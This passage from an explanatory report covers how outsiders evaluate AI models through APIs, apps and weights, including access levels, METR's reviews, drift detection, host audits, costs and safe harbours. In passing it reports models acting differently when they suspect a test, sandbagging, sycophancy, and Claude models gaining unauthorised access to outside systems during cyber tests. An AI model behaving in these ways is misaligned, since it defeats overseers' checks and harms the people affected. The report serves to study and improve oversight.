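The AISI incident shows how hard this problem is to settle. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. A paying customer has far less access than either organisation, and so even less chance of telling which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

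A model that thinks it is being tested could also behave worse than usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had set up the tests incorrectly. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they were online. They may have done things that they would have avoided if they had known the systems were real.

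Testers of everyday harm can reduce the problem by making their conversations as ordinary as possible. A deployer can do better by studying its own logs, since real patients' questions give the model no signs of a test. Both approaches help much less with dangerous capabilities. A request to plan a cyberattack is unusual however the tester words it, and nobody can ethically replace the test with a real attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators with white-box access could also check the model's internal signals for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

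### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the weights can also try to bring out a hidden ability by altering the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much this adds. They studied open-weight models to which the makers or other researchers had applied "unlearning", a family of methods for removing harmful knowledge. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that used only inputs and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

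Fine-tuning undid even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Large training runs take many thousands of steps, so the knowledge had probably never left the model. The success of the tampering attacks also helped predict how well input-only attacks outside the comparison would work. These predictions tended to be too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk.

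A tester who only sends prompts can therefore establish only a minimum for what the model can do. If the best of a hundred prompts draws out part of a dangerous procedure, the model can do at least that much, and a better prompt might draw out more. Tampering with the model gives an estimate closer to the maximum. Together, the two estimates give a developer a range to plan for, although the upper one will overstate what customers can do if they can't change the weights.

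Internal signals can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent, which is difficult to get from replies. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester might tell the model that the user is conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the replies. Even if they match, the model may still pander in conversations the tester didn't try. A white-box tester could train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the values inside the network. If the program did no better than chance, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics, because the network doesn't seem to contain the information it would need. These methods are still imperfect, and the program might fail only because it was too simple.

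### How much access do evaluators get?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying the details. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched each to one of the standards the Code uses to describe appropriate access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Standard in the EU Code |
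|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, a version without refusal training, raw chains of thought, filters that can be switched off | System prompt, outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus detailed methods of internal tests and deployment settings | "The state of the art" |
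| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the values inside the network and to the filters | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | "More innovative" processes |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a model with much greater capabilities than the last, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the result. Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and longer under AL3. The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

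AL1 is black-box access, but a customer with an API key has much less access than AL1 provides. The customer can't test the model before release, turn off its filters or get a version without refusal training, and may not see its raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues put testing of the commercial product alone below AL1, in a separate category called "no external access before deployment".

Some evaluators have had partial AL2 access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses, which helped the institutes find problems for the companies to fix. AL3 was still largely a proposal in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

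Most evaluators had far less access than AL2 provides. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only black-box API access, and only a few had early or privileged access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

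### What METR found with more access

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of what deeper access adds. In the risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much of the argument concerns how Anthropic uses and monitors its models internally, which no API customer can observe.

For its review of the February 2026 report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR initially found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in May it said it expected Anthropic to change the public version (METR, 2026).

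In its next report, in August, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

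That last finding is important because a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view. Sending Claude more queries would not have corrected that view, since the weakness was in how Anthropic monitored its models. Still, the review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and saw only what the company had chosen to write down.

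METR went further in studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

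Here too the private evidence differed from the public account. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. This small difference matters if a company's safety rules depend on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

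Preparing for an outside review can itself also turn up problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

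### Terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR, an outside evaluator, would receive "employee-like access", which the company likened to the access of bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This is a change from the terms of METR's October 20 review, which Anthropic had the right to block entirely, though it neither did so nor removed anything. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

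The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that evaluate AI models, has tried to set minimum conditions that don't vary by contract. Its standard, AEF-1, requires that evaluators get enough technical access to do the assessment they were assigned. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can.

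Neither Anthropic's terms nor the Forum's standard gives an evaluator the legal powers of a bank examiner. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. This is the most serious objection, because an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism without being asked. METR's blunt verdict on the August report is some evidence that it hasn't done so, but a verdict that Anthropic's models were too dangerous to use would be a harder test.

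Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to show the public what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. METR said that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

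Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, told reporters that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The paying customer has an advantage in repeatability. If the charity publishes its 500 conversations, its settings and the name of the snapshot, anyone with an API account can run the same test until the developer retires that snapshot. The developer can run it too, and will find the result harder to dismiss.

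## Is the tested model the one people use, and does it stay the same?

A published test helps other people only if it describes the model they use. A result from the API may not hold for the developer's own chat app, even when the API and the app list the same model name. The model behind that name may also change after the test, sometimes without announcement.

### What the app adds

Besides adding its hidden system prompt and details from earlier chats, a chat app may apply stricter rules to a question about dieting if the company knows or guesses that the user is a teenager. It may also search the web, run the reply through extra filters, or pass the conversation to a different model (routing). An API tester can write a similar system prompt and sometimes turn on search, but can't reliably copy the rest.

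Search alone can change where a model's advice comes from. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's app drew mainly on editorial and product-review sites, while its API drew more on manufacturers and brands. Gemini combined three or more types of source in 69.9% of its API replies, compared with 19.0% in its app. A consumer group that tested shopping advice only through the API would misjudge what shoppers see.

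Routing is a bigger obstacle for anyone testing for harm. OpenAI has used a router that moves especially sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. A suicide-prevention charity would want to test exactly these conversations, but Kirgis and colleagues point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that outsiders had no way to test the router at scale through the API.

### How big is the difference?

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts to the API and the app, within seconds of each other, for seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate. The gap was widest on a test of sycophancy. In this test, the model reads two versions of a personal dispute, the second with right and wrong reversed, and loses a point if it sides with the writer both times.

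| Test (higher is better) | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, average of all seven systems | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| Sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an API test would have found about half the rate that app users saw. But scores were sometimes better in the app, as the last row shows, so subtracting a fixed amount from an API score wouldn't correct it. Rankings also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 beating Haiku 4.5 by five points on the pronoun test through the API but narrowly losing to it in the app.

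The cause is hard to identify. The researchers switched off memory and, where they could, web search, so those features probably explain little of the gap. Adding the apps' system prompts, as far as outsiders know them, made the API's replies about as inconsistent as the app's but barely changed the accuracy gap. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model. Most users won't have switched off memory and search, so the difference they see could be larger or smaller.

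*LLM Spirals of Delusion* has the best comparison for a serious harm, though a small one. The researchers ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, 14 each for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app and through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. The app also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often, mostly because the API version hardly ever did so. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, but the difference was smaller. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave personality questionnaires to seven models, also found more hostility in the apps than through the API, although one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions.

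A group concerned about app users can still run its main test through the API, but it should then repeat a random sample of the conversations by hand in the app and report both results.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirements

Wang and colleagues tested one model under the name `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` and another as `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. The first name refers to a fixed snapshot, so another researcher can repeat the test on the same model. The second is a moving alias, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time. Anyone who repeats a test through an alias gets whatever model it refers to that day, so a different result could mean that the first test was wrong or that the model has changed.

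Aliases are still useful, because the apps change often too. OpenAI's documentation described the "latest" names for GPT-4o and GPT-5 as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. A tester may have to choose between a snapshot that others can retest and an alias that is closer to what people use.

Kirgis and colleagues showed how much a model's behaviour can change under the same alias by comparing their own API results from October 2025 with another project's results from August. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening prompts and the same automatic grader. In August, the model behind `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting help). By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which suggests that the change in GPT-5 did not come from a difference in how the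 two teams ran the test.

Once a snapshot is retired, outside researchers can no longer retest it. Its retirement can also affect a study of another model if the study used the snapshot as its grader. The grader in that August-to-October comparison was the GPT-5 snapshot due for shutdown in December 2026. After that, researchers can still read the old grades, but they can't use the same grader on new conversations.

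### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration of drift, a change in how a model behaves under the same name. The paper compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%.

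Many readers took the first version of the paper, published in July, as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had measured behaviour, not capability. The June model often added explanatory text around its programs, which stopped them from running unedited, but nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The mathematics test in the first version was also flawed, because all 500 of its numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that neither snapshot was doing the arithmetic, since the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

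Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and their revised results largely support the objection:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 488 of 500 | 352 of 500 | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 12 of 500 | 499 of 500 | 51.1% |

The March model did better on these composites than we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account. A likely reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which are easy to spot.

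Both sides agreed that the behaviour had changed, which is what matters to someone who relies on the model. A clinic's software that expects only a dose warning may stop working if the model starts adding a friendly introduction. OpenAI acknowledged that after an update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

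### Detecting a change in a closed model

Even a snapshot can behave differently if the system running it malfunctions. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone detected the bugs, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for customers to do their own monitoring.

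With a closed model, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against, so they can only compare today's outputs with earlier ones. The charity could rerun all 500 of its conversations every week, but it could detect changes more cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token of output, averaged the token probabilities that some APIs return, and checked whether the average later changed. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

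Many APIs don't report probabilities, so the 2026 method needs only text. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. A model gives each possible token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much small differences in score matter. With two leading tokens, the chance of choosing the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the first token's lead in score and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, each appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises only to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears.

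To find such prompts, the tester sets the temperature as low as the API allows, sends many random inputs three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services in the study. The tester then records how often each answer appears and repeats the requests later. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) from 34 providers, and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only methods.

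An alarm shows that something has changed, but that could be the model, the system prompt or just the hardware. The charity would still have to rerun its conversations to learn whether the advice had become more harmful. The test can also miss a change, such as a new filter that acts only on medical questions, because random inputs may not trigger it.

### Checking a host against the real weights

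Many companies host open-weight models they did not develop. A host can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or a quantized version, which stores each weight with less precision. Anyone can download the original weights, so a customer can check whether the host is running the model it advertises.

The obvious ways to check which model an API is serving work badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to identify themselves usually gave their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a host can change the answer with one line in the system prompt. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized version. Comparing outputs exactly also failed, because even with randomness off, replies from API services never completely matched those from a local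 copy, and a mismatch does not prove that the provider cheated.

A statistical comparison allows for harmless variation. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed one that a university paying for a hosted model could run as follows:

1. Download the advertised model and run it locally with the host's settings.
2. Send the host 100 ordinary prompts, once each. A dishonest host might recognise unusual prompts as a test and send them to the real model.
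3. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy. These form the reference distribution.
4. Score every reply by how unlikely the local copy considers its words, and find where the host's reply ranks among the 100 local ones, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are evenly spread. If the models are the same, about ten should fall in each tenth of the range.
6. Flag the host only if an honest one would produce ranks this uneven less than 5% of the time. This 5% is the false-alarm rate, which the tester must choose before seeing the results.

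The measure of unevenness in step 5 is the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even, so ω² grows as the ranks bunch together. If the university repeats the test, it needs to choose the false-alarm rate carefully, because a daily check at 5% would wrongly flag an honest host about 18 times a year.

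Zhu and colleagues summarised each result as the average chance of detection over every possible share of substituted replies. That average was at least 0.86 when the host had secretly added a prompt that disables a model's safeguards. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for heavily quantized models (4 bits per weight) and only 0.05 to 0.13, barely better than the false-alarm rate, for lightly quantized ones (8 bits).

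Honest hosts also choose different temperatures, add default system prompts or discourage repetition, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates these choices. It scores how improbable each reply is under the advertised model, then finds the one temperature that makes the whole batch look as typical as possible. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings, which shift all replies together. Individual replies from a substitute model still stand out, so the tester counts those scoring more than three standard deviations above the average expected for the advertised model. The tester sets the limit for this count by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test flagged the host if at least eight of 200 replies scored that high.

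The team collected 143,955 responses. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The team also simulated endpoints where a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, by combining real API replies from the substitute with replies from the advertised model run locally. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, and in one of those the test essentially never detected it. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

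A flag doesn't prove fraud. In 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the type of request, the test also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt. Neither test can verify GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because both tests need the advertised model's weights. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but the company serving the model would have to adopt it. In their trial, the hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%.

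### Practical faults and the records to keep

Brundage and colleagues list several everyday problems that evaluators face when using APIs. Evaluators can't prevent most of these problems but can limit their effects.

| Fault | Effect on the test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced changes, such as new reasoning settings | The same request produces a different kind of reply | Set every option explicitly and save the full request |
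| A model update during the test | The result mixes two versions | Run conversations in random order and repeat a small fixed set throughout |
| A weaker or quantized model served when demand is high | Results depend on the time of day | Spread requests over several days and log the time of each |
| Very low rate limits | The sample is small, or the test takes so long that the model changes | Check the limit first and report the number of requests completed |
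| Time-outs, and bugs that appear only after hours of use | Replies are missing, perhaps from the hardest prompts | Save every error and retry, and count missing replies separately |

An update during a test can be easy to miss. Suppose the charity finds five harmful conversations in its first 250 and one in its next 250. The overall rate is 1.2%, but if the developer updated the model halfway through, that figure matches neither the old version's rate (2%) nor the new one's (0.4%). With so few failures, the charity could not tell from the totals whether the drop came from an update or from chance, so it needs the repeated fixed set.

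For each request, the charity should keep the exact model name it sent, any version name the API returned, the date and time, the system prompt, all settings, and the complete raw reply. It should also note whether it used the developer's own API or another company's. For an app test, it should also record the subscription type, the age on the account, the country, and whether memory and search were on. If a model graded the replies, the charity should keep the grader's version and instructions too.

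*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) shows why version names matter. The project's website tracks which Wikipedia pages OpenAI's systems flag over time. It used GPT-4.1 in July 2025 and GPT-5 from August, so a jump in August could reflect the new model. Readers can check for this because the site lists the model and date beside each result. But the project always used an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, for OpenAI's separate moderation service, so a change in those results could come from a new version that the name does not reveal.

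## Who can afford to test, and who is allowed to?

A short test of a leading hosted model costs tens of dollars. A thorough test of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task, can cost tens of thousands. Developers also decide who may use their strongest models, and they can suspend a paying customer whose tests look like misuse.

### Working out the bill

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* page and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75.

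A university group that sends 5,000 questions of 300 tokens each and gets 200-token answers uses 1.5 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. On Astra, the input costs $12 and the output $40, for a total of $52. Google bills a model's chain of thought as output, according to its price list. If OpenAI does the same for Astra and the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens per question, the total rises to $452.

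Testing an agent costs far more, because its software usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyberattack test in which AISI, the British government's evaluator, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A run that used all 100 million tokens would cost $960 on Astra if 95 million of them were input.

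The table applies the same arithmetic to the health charity's conversations. It assumes ten exchanges per conversation, a 500-token system prompt, 50-token questions and 200-token replies. Only the second row includes separate reasoning tokens.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 short questions | $52 | $13 | $5 |
| The same, with reasoning | $452 | $113 | $42 |
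| 500 conversations | $107 | $27 | $10 |
| 30,000 conversations | $6,420 | $1,605 | $602 |
| One agent run of 100 million tokens | $960 | $240 | $90 |
| Twenty such runs | $19,200 | $4,800 | $1,800 |

The charity can easily afford 500 conversations. Reading them will cost more, because two nurses who each spend five minutes on every transcript will need 83 hours in total. Chat tests become expensive when the failure is rare. A tester would need nine million replies to forecast rare failures from 900 prompts by repeated sampling, and these would cost about $94,000 on Astra even with short questions and answers.

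Google halves its prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the results, and Anthropic does the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. Batch processing suits sets of questions better than agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the previous reply. Agents benefit more from caching discounts, which lower the price of text the model has recently processed. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the $960 run on Astra would cost about $330.

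A small budget can also change the finding. AISI's larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the tokens ran out. A group that could afford only 10 million tokens would have reported a less capable model. Even twenty safe runs, costing $19,200 on Astra, would be consistent with a true failure rate of 14%.

Retests may cost more than the original test. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists the same increase for the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon from December 1. Google offers free access to some models, but it uses what free users send to improve its products. A tester's questions could therefore end up in training data, which would spoil a retest.

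### What evaluators have paid

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports what several projects spent on testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on standard tasks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. An independent reproduction cost $46,000. Running one agent through GAIA, a single benchmark, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including $1,320 for another model to grade the work. OpenAI built a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one.

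These bills are for older models at older prices, and most cover only one attempt at each task. On one benchmark, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single try but only 25% of the time when all eight tries had to succeed. Repeating HAL's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Testers can cut the cost of question sets by using fewer questions. Researchers reduced one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The best comparable method for agents gives a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. These shortcuts preserve average scores and rankings, so they suit someone comparing models, but not someone looking for a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, who needs the trials they remove.

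Groups could also save money by publishing their full logs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists paying separately for overlapping runs, then publishing little more than a final score.

### Who pays for outside testing?

Developers give away some access as credits. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* commits $10 million in API credits to security teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That would buy about 250 programmes the size of HAL's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund consists of Claude usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

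Both schemes pay people to use a model to secure other software. A team that wants to test whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice would not fit either one.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They found that some developers offered researchers subsidised API access, but chose the recipients and could favour work that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less.

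Philanthropists fund some of the rest. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project to test models for manipulation on behalf of the EU's AI Office. The grant is less than the estimated cost of running HAL's programme eight times.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced the evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared in several companies' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. These organisations' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

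The 68% figure is based on what developers cite, so it leaves out most work by journalists, consumer groups and deployers. Another ICML 2026 study, summarised by MCML, a German research centre, found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Independent testing is therefore less scarce than it appears from the system cards, but much of it is missing from release documents.

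Outside evaluators rely on developers' goodwill, and disputes over publication already threaten their independence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions that cover access, evaluators' pay, and when evaluators should step aside, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes.

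### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A developer's usage policy prohibits certain requests to its models. Anyone testing whether a model will help plan an attack has to make a prohibited request, and the company may be unable to tell the tester from an attacker through its monitoring. The company can then close the account, as happened to some of GAO's covert testers, or take legal action. A suspension may also end the tester's unrelated work on the same account.

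*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed company practice in March 2024 and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of suspension led some other researchers to choose milder topics, delay their work or share results only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. These accounts came from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, so they show how restrictions discouraged research but not how often.

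Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts, either by letting universities or nonprofits authorise researchers or by providing a transparent appeal after a suspension. Five months later, Harrington and Vermeulen still found that few developers offered adequate appeals, and concluded that existing legal promises might not be enough to reassure researchers.

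### Which companies offer a safe harbour?

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour policy that month, but defined the protected work as good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who tricks an IBM service into revealing another customer's data would have a good claim to protection if they met the other conditions. The clinic, with its evidence of bad dosing advice, would have a much weaker claim, because a model can give bad advice without any breach of security.

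In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a broader standard called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). It gives companies a common text for authorising AI tests and protecting the people who run them. CyberScoop reports that it is meant for researchers who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. The framework protects a tester only if the company responsible for the system adopts it.

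American testers also have some reassurance from the Justice Department, which announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still close a tester's account or sue. Testers therefore need to check whether each developer's policy covers harmful behaviour, protects their account, and allows publication.

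### Models that payment does not buy

Some models are closed to ordinary customers at any price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, with the same starting price. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but only vetted organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can use Mythos.

Fable's safeguards pass many questions about these subjects to weaker models. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. An academic who sends Fable 500 biology questions could therefore be measuring a mixture of two models. Finout, a company that tracks cloud spending, reported that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. A test containing only biology questions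 could trigger them far more often.

OpenAI has a tiered programme for security work called Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, and OpenAI asks them for a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity but does not guarantee approval. This tier reduces refusals on some general models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, an organisation must pass the higher tier's checks and then obtain separate approval. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, but says a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

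These programmes select people to defend computer systems or do scientific research. Someone who wants to test whether GPT-6 Cyber would help an attacker has a different purpose and may not qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Governments can also influence who gets access. Anthropic restored some American organisations' access to the earlier Mythos 5 only after the US government approved the move.

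Other models are available to nobody outside the developer except invited evaluators, such as the METR staff who tested internal models from four companies.

### Why developers restrict access

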